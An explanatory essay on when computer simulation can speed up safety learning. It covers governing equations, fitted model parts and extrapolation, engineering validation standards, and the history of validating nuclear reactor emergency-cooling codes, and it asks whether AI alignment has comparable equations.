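# When simulation speeds up safety science: known governing equations, and whether machine learning and alignment have them

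## What a simulation is made of, and five questions to ask of its predictions

A computer simulation solves a mathematical description of a system to predict how it will behave. Engineers use simulations to compare designs, reduce physical testing and study accidents they cannot stage. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), lists safety in "untestable accident environments" among the ordinary uses. In some fields, simulation seems to have shortened the time needed to make a dangerous technology safe, but other fields that also had computers gained much less from them.

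One explanation is that the successful fields already had governing equations, which describe how a system's state changes and were established independently of that system. The conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy are the usual examples. Physicists had tested them on many other systems long before anyone simulated a car crash.

In its strong form, the explanation is that simulation cannot speed up safety learning at all where governing equations are missing. In its weak form, it is that simulation did speed up safety learning, but mainly where the equations were known and experimenters had tested them. One clear counterexample would refute the strong form, but the weak form describes a tendency, so only the balance of cases can settle it. Both forms are only about simulation, and there are other ways to learn faster.

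The answer affects how long a careful transition to advanced AI would take. Safety sciences have tended to take decades to mature, and Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, asks whether people could compress decades of lessons from online platforms into the shorter time that AI allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Eli Lifland (2026) replied to a sequel in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to accelerate safety research with AI. Much of that research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims and keep to the limits its developers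 intend, including in situations they did not test. "Many years" might be too long an estimate if simulation could do for alignment what it did for some branches of engineering, but simulation would save little or no time if alignment lacks whatever made it work there.

### The basic terms, with a falling ball

Suppose someone wants to know how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres, but has only a 60-metre tower and has never timed a softball. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, works through this case. The drop time is the quantity of interest, which is the number or outcome that the simulation must predict and that a decision depends on.

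Gravity speeds the ball up and air slows it down. In the standard form,

dv/dt = g − (3/8) · C_D · ρ_air / (ρ_ball · R) · v²

where v is the ball's speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, R the ball's radius, and ρ_air and ρ_ball the densities of the air and the ball. Underneath lies Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and that is the governing equation. The drag term has a humbler status. Air flows around a ball in a complicated way, and the term stands in for all of it with a single number, C_D. It is a fitted part: a component of a simulation whose form or constants come from data and not from established theory. Engineers also call such a component a closure or an embedded model.

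Calibration means setting the constants of the fitted parts from measurements. The Council's imaginary experimenters start knowing only that g lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared and C_D between 0.2 and 2.0. (Nobody would fit g in practice, because physicists know it very accurately, but the Council treats it as uncertain to show how to handle an uncertain constant.) They drop a basketball and a baseball from 20, 40 and 60 metres, and a bowling ball at 10-metre intervals from 10 to 60 metres. The times of these twelve drops, measured with a typical error of 0.1 seconds, confine g and C_D to a much smaller region.

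The two remaining checks are verification and validation. Verification means checking that the computer solves the chosen equations correctly. Validation means checking against experiment that the chosen equations describe reality well enough for a stated use. Clementi and Barba (2020), in *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics*, give the engineers' mnemonic: "verification is solving the equations right, and validation is solving the right equations". How well the equations must describe reality depends on the use. The National Research Council notes that the crude starting ranges for g and C_D may already be good enough if the only question is whether the softball takes more than ten seconds.

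The tested range is the set of conditions under which someone has compared a model, or one of its fitted parts, with experiment. Prediction outside that range, or of a quantity nobody has measured, is extrapolation. The softball prediction extrapolates to both a new height and a new ball. How serious this is depends on how the analyst defines the range. A cautious analyst would accept only the three balls already dropped, from 10 to 60 metres, and would decline to predict a softball's fall even from 40 metres. A more liberal analyst would point out that the softball's radius and density lie between those of the other three. But the softball also differs from them in surface smoothness, which affects drag. According to the Council, how to widen the stated uncertainty for such differences was an open research question.

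The new height is less of a concern than it looks, because drag depends on speed and surface, not directly on height. With ordinary sizes and weights and a C_D of about 0.4, a softball reaches roughly 30 metres per second after falling 100 metres. The baseball reached about 28 from 60 metres, and the bowling ball about 33. The softball's fall is therefore far higher than the tested drops but barely, if at all, faster. The bowling ball's drops hardly constrain C_D, though, because air delays it by only about 0.05 seconds over 60 metres, which is less than the timing error.

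A smooth curve drawn through the measured times, without using the physics, might fit the twelve drops just as well. But nothing constrains the curve beyond 60 metres, and it gives no basis for predicting how long a softball would take to fall.

### Why the whole can extrapolate while its parts do not

*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) formalizes this intuition. It explains what justifies trusting a prediction of something not yet observed. This question is narrower than the claim about safety learning, and the paper doesn't cover how engineering fields matured, but both forms of the claim depend on the mechanism it describes.

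They begin with the reliable theory, written as

R(u, τ; r) = 0

Here u is the state of the system, for example the velocity and pressure of a fluid at every point. The letter r stands for the scenario: the shape of the object, the conditions at its edges and whatever else defines the problem. R is the theory itself, such as the conservation laws. The remaining symbol, τ, is a quantity that the theory needs but does not supply, such as the stress inside a material. If one knew how τ depended on u and r, the equation would fix the state for any scenario. Usually one does not, and puts a fitted part in its place:

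τ ≈ τ_m(u; s, θ)

Calibration must set the constants θ. The scenario variables s are those that affect the fitted part, and they may differ from r. We then use the state to compute both what an experimenter can measure, y = Y(u, τ; r), and the quantity of interest, q = Q(u, τ; r).

Because r and s differ, a simulation can extrapolate to a new scenario without extrapolating its fitted part. For a building under load, the scenario r includes the whole layout of the structure and all the forces on it, so every new building is a new r. The fitted part is the rule that relates stress to strain in the steel. That rule depends only on local conditions, s, chiefly how far the steel at a given point has stretched and how warm it is. A laboratory can cover the range of those conditions with small samples. The engineer can then simulate a building that nobody has built and check, point by point, whether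 the computed strains stay within what the laboratory tested. The step from small sample to large building rests on the conservation laws, which nobody doubts in this setting. Oliver and colleagues require that the less reliable parts of a model stay within the range where someone has calibrated and tested them.

A correction fitted to the outputs has no such protection. Kennedy and O'Hagan's well-established statistical method adds an error term to the model's output: y = Y(u, τ_m; r) + δ_y. The method learns δ_y from the gap between computed and measured values, which works within the range of the measurements. The quantity of interest, q, needs its own error term, δ_q. But the prediction is needed because q hasn't been measured, so there are no data from which to learn δ_q. It can't be derived from δ_y either, because there is no known relation between the errors in different outputs.

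Oliver and colleagues therefore move the error term into the fitted part of the model, where the error arises, by writing τ ≈ τ_m + ε_m. The governing equations then carry the uncertainty through to both y and q, so a modeller can learn about ε_m from measurements of y and use that knowledge to predict q. This depends on having a trusted R, and without one the modeller has to go back to fitting outputs.

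The argument also applies when the fitted part is learned rather than written by hand. *Differentiable Physics-Neural Models enable Learning of Non-Markovian Closures* (2025) describes a neural network trained as a fitted part inside physical equations. The combined model needed less data than a purely data-driven equivalent and gave more physically consistent results. Its predictions still correlated strongly with the truth when the source moved, although the training data included no moving sources. We would expect this if the equations make the extrapolation possible. However, this is one physics problem, and the data only weakly constrained the learned terms, so some of the success may not transfer.

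### A spring, a damper and a hidden fault

Oliver and colleagues test their scheme on a small example in which they know the truth and the imagined modeller does not. A mass m is attached to a spring and to a damper, a fluid-filled device that resists motion as a door closer does. Newton's second law gives

m·x″ = f_s + f_d

where x is the position of the mass, x″ its acceleration, and f_s and f_d the forces from the spring and the damper. This is the trusted theory. The two forces are the fitted parts, and the modeller gives each the simplest form there is: f_s = −k·x and f_d = −c·x′, where x′ is the speed and k and c are unknown constants.

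The mass starts at rest at x = 4. The modeller has measured its position at nine moments for m = 1 and again for m = 2, with a typical error of 0.01, and wants to predict its top speed for m = 5. The modeller has no measurements for m = 5 and has not measured speed directly for any mass.

The modeller cannot see that the damper heats up as it works, which thins its fluid and weakens the damping. In the true system, k is 3 and c is exp(T₀/T − 1), where T is the temperature of the fluid and T₀ = 20 is that of the surroundings. The fluid gains heat from the motion and loses it to the surroundings, so T changes and c has no single correct value.

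The conclusions the modeller may draw depend on what else the modeller knows, and the paper works through the exercise for three states of knowledge.

A modeller who trusts both simple formulas fits them to the m = 1 data and gets k ≈ 2.95 and c ≈ 0.8. The result looks close to the measurements on a plot, but the measurements are so precise that the fit is still very poor. The paper scores each measurement from 0 to 1 for how plausible it is under the model, and counts scores below 0.05 or 0.01 as implausible. At times 2, 6 and 8 the score is about one in a million or lower, so the model fails on the same data used to calibrate it. The errors are small, but nobody can tell how large they would be at m = 5, so Oliver and colleagues reject the prediction.

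A second modeller suspects that the damper formula is wrong but doesn't know how. The modeller could let c vary at random and estimate how wide a spread would cover the data. The paper concludes that this can't support a prediction for m = 5, however well it fits. A spread that covers the misfit at one mass can't be used to predict the misfit at another unless the modeller has some idea of the cause.

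The third modeller has noticed that the damper gets warm, but has no formula for the temperature or its effect. The modeller can still reason that a heavier mass swings more slowly and loses energy at a lower rate, so the fluid heats less and c should vary less. If so, the spread in c learned at m = 1 is wider than m = 5 requires, and a prediction that uses it will overstate its uncertainty.

The modeller can test this hypothesis. With the spread included, every measurement at m = 1 scores at least about 0.4, and so does every measurement at m = 2, although the m = 2 data were not used in the calibration. The modeller then recalibrates on the m = 2 data alone, and the standard deviation of c drops from about 0.041 to 0.023, as expected from the warm damper. The modeller predicts the top speed for m = 5 only after these checks, and the true value falls in a range to which the prediction had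 assigned reasonable probability.

The second and third modellers use the same equations, the same random c and the same data. They differ only in one piece of physical knowledge, which determines whether the prediction can be relied on or is out of bounds. Putting the fitted k and c back into the equation of motion gives top speeds of about 5.0 for m = 1, 3.8 for m = 2 and 2.6 for m = 5. Although m = 5 is outside the data, the damper moves no faster and the spring stretches no further than in the measured runs.

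This toy example is only limited evidence about real systems. The authors built the hidden fault themselves and gave the third modeller the right hint, and the trend in c is based on just two masses. They concede that many phenomena in a real device could break the argument. The example makes the logic clear, but finding out whether real systems work out as conveniently requires looking at the historical record.

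### Five questions

Each step of the third modeller's reasoning could have failed, and these possible failures lead to five questions to ask about any simulation's prediction.

*Can one compute the quantity of interest from the model's state?* In other words, does the function Q exist? In mechanics this step is easy to overlook, because a top speed comes straight out of x. In other fields it can be the whole difficulty, because a model may track one set of variables accurately while the decision depends on something that nobody knows how to derive from them. For instance, programmers know the equations of neural network training exactly, but those equations describe the network's internal numbers rather than its behavior. Even within physics, the answer varies from one quantity to the next. The National Research Council gives the example of a component for which a simulation may estimate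 the average stress much better than the maximum stress, which is often what causes failure. Calling a model "accurate" therefore means little unless one specifies the quantity.

*Has anyone established the equations independently of the system at hand?* The approach depends on knowledge that the modeller does not have to test again, so the support for the equations must come from outside the system being simulated. The equations need not be exactly true. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but Oliver and colleagues point out that its predictions are sound wherever its faults have no significant effect on the answer. Equations adopted because they fitted this system's past behaviour are a fitted part of the model, and they extrapolate no better than any other fitted part. Calibration cannot fix a model whose equations are wrong. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* explains that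 when a model lacks a vital principle, adjusting its constants makes one error compensate for another, so agreement with the data improves while the model stays unfit for forecasting.

*Can a computer solve the equations accurately enough?* The methods for checking this are mature. Programmers run the code on problems with known solutions, then estimate the numerical error in each quantity of interest separately, since a small error in one does not imply a small error in another. The National Research Council cautions that no number of passed tests proves a complex code free of mistakes. The more common obstacle is computing time. The air around a falling ball also obeys well-known equations, but modellers use a drag coefficient largely because solving those equations for every drop would take far too long. When the computer cannot resolve a process, the modeller replaces it with a fitted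 part. The harder question is then usually whether that part has been tested over the range where it will be used.

*Do the fitted parts stay within their tested range?* For the steel in a building, you can check this by looking up the computed strains. Oliver and colleagues admit that for many fitted parts nobody has worked out which variables define the range, and they call this a significant research challenge. A change of setting can also bring in fitted parts that the experiment did not test. For example, *Non-Deterministic Extension of Plasma Wind Tunnel Data Calibrated Model Predictions* (2024), which applies the same framework to hypersonic flight, explains that simulating the flight typically takes additional fitted parts, each with its own constants and error, while simulating the wind tunnel takes some that the flight does not.

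Predictions outside the range are hard to check in practice, because people usually lack measurements from there. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) uses a diffusion problem with an exact mathematical solution, so the error can be measured at every step away from the training data, but few real problems have such a solution. *Efficient Closure Learning in Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a simple epidemic model. Two methods of learning a fitted part both held up reasonably in new scenarios, but both lost accuracy in the one furthest from the calibration. The idea of a range also becomes less useful as the number of variables grows. The National Research Council observes that with very many variables, virtually every new problem lies outside the region that a finite set of experiments encloses.

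*Is there an experiment close enough to the real use to expose a missing phenomenon?* A model can pass every test of its parts and still omit something that appears only when the parts work together. Suppose a fitted part should depend on temperature, but nobody has realised this. Bench tests at constant temperature will never reveal the omission. A larger test will reveal it only if the temperature varies and the measured quantities are sensitive to that part. Engineers therefore arrange their experiments as a pyramid. The base consists of many cheap, well-controlled tests of single parts, which are best for calibration. The upper levels have a few expensive tests, first of assemblies and then of systems much like the real one. These tests produce scarce, noisy data, but they can reveal unforeseen effects. This is why developers of reactor cooling codes paid for a scaled-down reactor.

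Whether a model passes validation can depend on the choice of test. In *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (2023), a model of a simulated projectile underestimates friction. In one plausible-looking validation test, the model agrees well with the true trajectory, and an engineer would probably have wrongly accepted it. A second test, chosen so that its outcome depends on the same things as the quantity of interest, shows a large discrepancy, and the model would probably have failed. This approach is limited because it relies on the model to find a test that will reveal its errors. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that if the model omits a phenomenon altogether, and the measured quantities happen to be insensitive to it, their procedure cannot detect the omission or even that the tests were inadequate.

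Bad answers to some of these questions are harder to fix than bad answers to others. Faster computers and better algorithms can fix an inaccurate solution, and further experiments, given money and years, can widen a tested range or supply the missing large-scale test. Neither can produce governing equations where none exist, or a link from the state to the quantity of interest. Those require a discovery, and nobody can predict when one will come. If the weak form of the claim is right, having both the equations and the link should roughly separate the fields that gained from simulation from those that did not.

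### How the professions wrote the checks down

Engineers have turned much of this into formal standards. According to Clementi and Barba, ASME formed its first committee on verification and validation in 2001, for solid mechanics, and approved its first guide in 2006. Later guides have kept its principles. Verification comes before validation. The intended use determines how accurate a model must be. A complex system is validated from its components up to the whole, and each result applies only to one model and one use. Clementi and Barba add that published studies often fall short of these principles, because researchers tend to compare a model with a single stylised benchmark and seldom work up from components or assess how well the model predicts.

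By March 2026, ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026) listed eleven documents, including standards for solids, for fluids and heat transfer, for medical devices, and for scaling up from nuclear test facilities. ASME's shared vocabulary, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), appeared only sixteen years after the first guide.

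NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) descends from a document that the agency wrote in response to the loss of the shuttle Columbia. It grades the evidence for a model's validation from 0 to 4:

| Level | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | Too little evidence to judge |
| 1 | The concept of the model suits a clearly stated problem |
| 2 | Agreement with measurements on a representative system, for at least some important outputs |
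| 3 | Agreement with the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs, over much of its operating range |
| 4 | Agreement with the real system in its operating environment, for all outputs, over the whole operating range |

At levels 2 to 4, analysts can replace the measurements with results from a more detailed simulation that has itself reached the same level. It is still hard to reach the top of the scale when simulating an accident that is too dangerous to stage, and such accidents are often the reason for simulating. NASA allows analysts to use a model beyond its tested range, but they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and with what consequences for the result. The standard requires analysts to determine and report the levels but sets no pass mark, so the decision-makers must judge whether the evidence is enough.

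All these standards were developed around physics-based models. Clementi and Barba mentioned in 2020 that ASME's newest committee, its seventh, would cover machine-learning models, but the 2026 portfolio contains no standard from that committee.

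## Testing a simulation against experiments: emergency cooling of nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in the fuel goes on decaying. At first, this decay produces about 5% of the reactor's full power. If the cooling water escapes, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident, that is enough heat to melt the core. Engineers had computers and knew the governing equations for such an accident from the beginning. But American regulators did not write realistic simulations of it into their rules until 1988, twenty-six years after the government first planned the largest of the experiments supporting those simulations.

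### What happens when a pipe breaks

*How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?* (Leeper, 1973) describes the accident in a pressurized-water reactor, where high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. Leeper was president of the company that ran the government's reactor tests in Idaho, so he had an interest in how that question was answered. Pumps push the water down the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap inside the wall of the reactor vessel, and then up through the core. The core is a bundle of thin metal tubes filled with uranium oxide pellets. The metal of the tubes, called the cladding, holds the radioactive material in.

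Suppose the pipe between a pump and the vessel snaps. Water bursts out, and the pressure falls until the remaining water, at about 300°C, begins to boil. This stops the chain reaction, which needs liquid water to slow its neutrons. During the next phase, called blowdown, a mixture of steam and droplets rushes out of the break for some seconds. Steam blankets the fuel, so the cladding temperature rises sharply. It dips as the flow changes, then climbs steadily. Tanks of pressurized water empty into the unbroken pipes. The water fills the bottom of the vessel and, in the last phase, called reflood, rises sputtering through the hot core. Pumps can then keep the core cool for as long as necessary.

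The key quantity is the highest temperature the cladding reaches. Hot cladding reacts with steam, which weakens the cladding and produces hydrogen and more heat. Since 1974 the American limit on this temperature has been 2200°F (1204°C).

Engineers could test single parts of a reactor and small-scale versions of a whole one, but they were not going to break the main pipe of a working power station as an experiment. They therefore needed a simulation to extend the results to full size. Leeper also wanted to put instruments in a few commercial plants, because their ordinary disturbances, though mild, happened at the right scale.

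The simulation divides the pipes and vessels into cells and keeps an account of mass, momentum and energy in each. For the steam in a pipe, the mass account has the standard form

∂(α·ρ_g)/∂t + ∂(α·ρ_g·v_g)/∂x = Γ

where α is the share of the volume filled by steam, ρ_g the density of the steam, v_g its speed, and Γ the mass of water that evaporates per unit of volume and time. The left-hand side is bookkeeping, and nobody disputes it. Γ is harder. It depends on how much surface the water exposes to the steam, and therefore on whether the water travels as a film, a froth or a spray. No computer could follow every droplet in a reactor, so Γ has to be a fitted part. The same goes for the drag between steam and water, the heat that passes from the cladding to each of them, the flow through the break, and the performance of a pump that is pumping foam.

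### The water that never reached the core

To check the early codes, engineers in Idaho built Semiscale, a small imitation of a reactor with electric heaters in place of fuel. Its primary system had a volume of 0.2 cubic metres, about as much as a bathtub, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's database. Between November 1970 and March 1971, the engineers broke its pipes and injected emergency water. In some of these tests, steam pressure kept all the emergency water out of the core, according to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site.

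The water has to fall down the downcomer while steam rises through it. If the steam is fast enough, it holds the water back and sweeps it round to the broken pipe, where the water leaves the reactor without cooling anything. Leeper describes the experiments that followed. The experimenters blew air up against falling water in a transparent plastic model and measured what fraction of the water went out of the break. They then repeated the measurement in a steel model with real steam, which, unlike air, condenses on cold water.

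Idaho National Laboratory recalls that the engineers had to explain their findings in Washington to people who were reluctant to believe that results from such a small apparatus could mean anything for a power station. Their doubt was reasonable. *Semiscale blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) project test report*, the project's own report on one of the tests, warned of "substantial and significant differences" between the apparatus and a large reactor, and presented the data as a way to assess the codes. Semiscale had exposed a phenomenon that designers had not expected, but they could not determine from the tests how strong it would be at full size.

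The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, issued interim safety criteria in June 1971, effective immediately. A court decision printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975) quotes the Commission explaining that it acted partly on the basis of its Semiscale tests. Public hearings began in January 1972, took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Four reactor manufacturers, the electricity companies and a coalition of about 60 outside organizations and individuals took part. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register (1974), the US government's official journal. It lowered the temperature limit from 2300°F to 2200°F, and its Appendix K specified how companies had to do the calculation.

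### Pessimism in place of knowledge

Where engineers could not yet calculate something reliably, Appendix K generally told them to assume the worst. Among its requirements:

- The reactor has been running without a break at 102% of its licensed power.
- The fuel's decay heat is 20% above the proposed industry standard.
- All the emergency water injected while steam is still sweeping it out of the break counts as lost.
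- Once a patch of cladding has dried out during blowdown, efficient boiling cannot resume there before reflood, even if the computed conditions would allow it.
- The most damaging single failure of emergency equipment has occurred.

The rule about lost water is based on the Semiscale result. Nobody could predict how much of the emergency cooling water would reach the core at full scale, so the regulators assumed that none would.

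Appendix K also approved specific fitted formulas by name. It listed six for the point at which boiling water stops wetting a hot surface, each based on its own set of experiments under steady conditions. By 1974, the law already required any computer program that used one of these formulas to check that conditions stayed within the tested range its developers had specified.

The pessimistic assumptions made up for missing validation, but they raised the calculated peak temperature by hundreds of degrees. Kessler and Fader (1977), working at the manufacturer Combustion Engineering, took a case in which the Appendix K method gave about 2200°F and recalculated it with assumptions they thought realistic. The peak fell by 980°F. A manufacturer would welcome that result, and they gave no confidence level for it. But Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988) report in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*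 that an Idaho study from the same year also found a large drop. Removing five of the pessimistic assumptions one after another lowered the peak during reflood by about 700°F.

A calculation can be pessimistic overall and still contain optimistic parts. One of the approved heat-transfer formulas, Dougall-Rohsenow, turned out to overstate cooling under some conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the successor of the old regulator, said in the Federal Register (1988) that companies could keep using it in calculations already approved, because the remaining pessimism was far larger than the error. This seems sensible, but the NRC knew how large the remaining pessimism was only because it had built realistic codes to compare with, and nobody could have made that check in 1974.

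### LOFT, a reactor built to lose its coolant

In early 1962 the government proposed LOFT as a single test. The plan was to run a small reactor at full power, melt it by removing its coolant, and find out whether the containment building would hold the radioactive material. According to OECD LOFT Project (1990), an account by the international group that later took over the facility, the purpose changed because commercial reactors had grown so much that their safety depended on emergency cooling. By the time LOFT was ready in 1976, it was meant to test the calculations of that cooling.

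The delay came partly from this redesign and partly from quality standards that Idaho's engineers thought better suited to a submarine. Suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps, and construction stopped in May 1968. In August 1973 Leeper reported that the apparatus was essentially complete. The first test with nuclear heat took place in December 1978.

LOFT had a real 50-megawatt core, half the normal height, and was about 1/50 the size of a power station in volume and power. It cost $50 million a year to run, largely regardless of the number of tests. The NRC carried out 36 experiments between 1976 and 1982. If the annual cost held throughout, each experiment cost roughly $8 million to $10 million, excluding construction. Ten countries then shared the cost of eight more experiments, which ran from 1983 to 1985, with analysis continuing until 1989.

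The first nuclear test imitated a complete break of a main pipe. The code had predicted a peak temperature of 1350°F and the return of cooling water within 90 seconds. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the fuel reached about 1000°F and the water returned in 44 seconds. Two more large-break tests took place by 1981, and in all three the cladding stayed far cooler than in the licensing calculations.

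Some of this margin was specific to LOFT, so the result does not cleanly confirm that power stations had a large one. In LOFT, water wetted the hot cladding again early in the accident and cooled it sharply, an effect that OECD LOFT Project considered likely to matter much less in a full-size core. British members of the project designed a test for February 1984 to suppress the early wetting by stopping the pumps and disconnecting their flywheels. The margin in that test was still significant. The codes computed the peak temperature satisfactorily in this test and in another large-break test, but had trouble with the flow inside the core and with the early cooling. The agreement on peak temperature is therefore weaker support for the codes than it seems, because errors in modelling the flow and cooling may have offset one another.

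### Three Mile Island

Until 1979, most of this effort went into studying the sudden break of a very large pipe. On 28 March of that year, the pumps that removed heat from the primary system stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as it should, but its decay heat raised the pressure and forced open a relief valve. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and water kept escaping.

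The operators could not see this, and their training had not prepared them for it. Faulty indicators led them to believe that too much water was entering the system, so they switched off the emergency pumps. According to Idaho National Laboratory, about a third of the core melted over the next sixteen hours.

The 1974 rule defined a loss-of-coolant accident as one that starts with a pipe break. It required analysts to consider breaks of every size and the worst single failure of emergency equipment, but the prescribed calculations assumed that the remaining equipment would run. At Three Mile Island, no pipe broke, and the emergency pumps worked until operators turned them off. Better-fitted models of steam and water would not have helped, because no governing equation predicts when a confused operator will switch off a pump. Analysts can simulate such an action only after someone has thought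 of it.

For several days the urgent worry was a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor. Engineers in Idaho altered Semiscale's pipes within twenty-four hours to resemble the damaged plant, and reported that the bubble was less of a threat than people feared. So at least part of the quick answer came from a test rig, even though simulation codes had existed for years.

LOFT then ran 25 further tests on small leaks and on accidents in which several things go wrong. Semiscale, which ran until 1986, also turned to these accidents. *Summary of Semiscale Small Break Loss-of-Coolant Accident Experiments (1979 to 1985)* (Loomis, 1985) catalogues many such experiments. Small leaks develop slowly, which leaves time for steam and water to separate under gravity and for operators to intervene, although these leaks had seemed the milder case.

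The two main families of codes, RELAP from Idaho and TRAC from Los Alamos, predicted the experiments poorly at first. The LOFT team had planned to analyse all its cooling experiments with a version called RELAP5/MOD1, but soon found that it did not predict small leaks satisfactorily. Two of the international tests show why. Both imitated a three-inch break in the pipe that carries hot water out of the vessel, but the operators stopped the main pumps early in one test and late in the other. The analysts expected the timing to strongly affect whether the core ran dry. But the smallest amount of water left in the core was very similar in both tests, because steam and water had separated in the pipe near the break, which the codes had not predicted well. The developers changed the models, and by mid-1984 they had a new version, RELAP5/MOD2, that the project accepted for small leaks.

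As expected, the governing equations held for small leaks as well as large ones. But small leaks created conditions in which the older experiments had barely tested the fitted parts of the simulation, and correcting those parts took five years and dozens of experiments.

The final LOFT test, in July 1985, went further by deliberately damaging the fuel. The centre of the core stayed above 2100 kelvin (about 1830°C) for more than four and a half minutes. Temperatures peaked when the emergency water returned, because the steam it produced reacted further with the hot cladding. About 80% of the hydrogen formed at this stage. Five years later, only preliminary calculations of the test existed, and none included this stage. For accidents this severe, the OECD LOFT Project expected the codes to help explain experiments but did not treat them as a substitute.

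### Fourteen steps from tests to a number

By the mid-1980s the codes were good enough that the NRC wanted to let companies use realistic calculations, provided that they also stated the uncertainty. That required a method for working it out. The NRC assembled a group from its own staff, national laboratories and universities, with nobody from industry, according to Carlson (2003), in *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology*. The group called its method Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty, or CSAU. Boyack and colleagues set out its fourteen steps, and most of them would make sense for any simulation:

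1. Choose one accident. A code may be accurate for one and poor for another. The group's worked example is a large break in a pipe that carries cold water to the vessel.
2. Choose one plant. The example uses a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops.
3. List everything physical that happens during the accident, and rank it by its influence on the quantity of interest.
4. Freeze the code, so that nobody can improve it halfway through and invalidate the earlier results. The group froze version 14.3 of TRAC-PF1/MOD1.
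5. Collect the documents. For every fitted part they must give its origin, the data behind it, its accuracy and its range.
6. Compare the needs from step 3 with the abilities from step 5, and write down what the code cannot do. TRAC, for instance, had no model for gas dissolved in the water.
7. Choose the experiments to compare with, including tests of single phenomena and tests of whole systems.
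8. Divide the plant into cells, and divide the experiments in the same way, so that errors from coarse cells show up in the comparison too.
9. Simulate the experiments. Record the average error (the bias) and the scatter around it.
10. Check whether the error changes with the size of the experiment.
11. Work out how uncertain the state of the plant is when the accident begins, for example how worn the fuel is.
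12. Run the simulation of the plant many times, varying each source of uncertainty over its range.
13. Combine the results, and add separately any known bias that the runs did not cover.
14. State the total uncertainty in the quantity of interest, for comparison with the limit.

The ranking in step 3 makes the rest of the method feasible, since nobody could quantify the error of every process in a reactor. In the example, experts ranked six phenomena highest: the flow through the break, the heat stored in the fuel, the behaviour of the pumps with a steam-water mixture, the loss of emergency water through the break, the effect of gases that do not condense, and steam binding, in which droplets carried out of the core evaporate further along and the extra steam pushes back against the rising water. The weakness of this approach is that a phenomenon no expert lists will not be ranked, tested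 or given an error bar. The whole-system experiments offer some protection, and Boyack and colleagues describe them as insurance against problems that would otherwise go unnoticed at full scale.

### Working the example

The group chose seven uncertain parameters for the blowdown peak. Four concerned the fuel: how unevenly it produces power, how well it conducts heat, how well heat crosses the gap between pellet and cladding, and how fast heat passes from the cladding to the fluid. The other three were the flow through the break, the performance of the pumps, and the lowest temperature at which a film of steam can keep water off the metal.

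They gathered 184 results from TRAC. One parameter differed from its normal value in 22 of them, two parameters in 98, three in 57, and four in 7. Running TRAC tens of thousands of times would have taken far too long, so they fitted a simple formula to these results that gives the peak temperature from the parameters. They then drew 50,000 random combinations of parameter values, treating every value within a parameter's range as equally likely, and used the formula to calculate the peak temperature for each. The TRAC runs had covered the same ranges, so the formula did not have to extrapolate.

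For blowdown, 95% of the sampled peaks were at or below 1447°F. The sampling left out five known biases, which the group estimated separately and added. The cladding temperature has three peaks, one in blowdown and two in reflood, and the biases differ between them (all figures in °F):

| | Blowdown | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the samples | 1162 | 978 | 758 |
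| 95% value of the samples | 1447 | 1399 | 1336 |
| Hottest channel, not modelled in detail to save money | +63 | +25 | −14 |
| Dissolved nitrogen | none | +18 | +18 |
| Heat-transfer formula wrongly built into the code | +47 | +84 | +160 |
| Steam binding | none | −9 | +106 |
| Loss of emergency water, corrected to full scale | none | −34 | −34 |
| 95% value with all biases | 1557 | 1483 | 1572 |

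After correction for biases, the highest peak temperature is 1572°F, which is 628°F below the limit. Before correction, the highest was the blowdown peak at 1447°F, which correction raises to 1557°F. The peak that is now highest had looked the least worrying. Errors accumulate as the accident goes on, so a late peak deserves suspicion even when it looks harmless.

The largest single correction, 160°F, came from a mistake in how TRAC implemented a heat-transfer formula, not from unknown physics. This was a failure of verification, and it remained in the code after years of use and testing. Because step 4 had frozen the code, the group could not repair the mistake and had to account for it as a bias.

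The correction for lost emergency water is small, but it took the longest to obtain. Analysts compared TRAC with downcomer experiments at 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 of full size, and with the first results from a full-size test vessel. TRAC overpredicted how much water would reach the bottom of the vessel in the small experiments and underpredicted it at full size. With only the small tests, an analyst would have called the code optimistic and corrected it in the wrong direction. For a fitted part like this one, size is one of the conditions that define the tested range, so several small experiments cannot replace a large one, even if they agree with one another.

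The NRC reported that the first full-scale test had shown more margin than the small tests led it to expect. The people in Washington who had doubted Semiscale in 1971 therefore had reason to question extrapolating from it, but they could not have known which way the difference would go. One critic asked the NRC to wait for the remaining full-scale tests before changing its rule. The NRC replied that those tests could only reduce the uncertainties. The change of sign shows why that was a risky claim to make about experiments nobody had done, although a margin of 628°F left a good deal of room for error.

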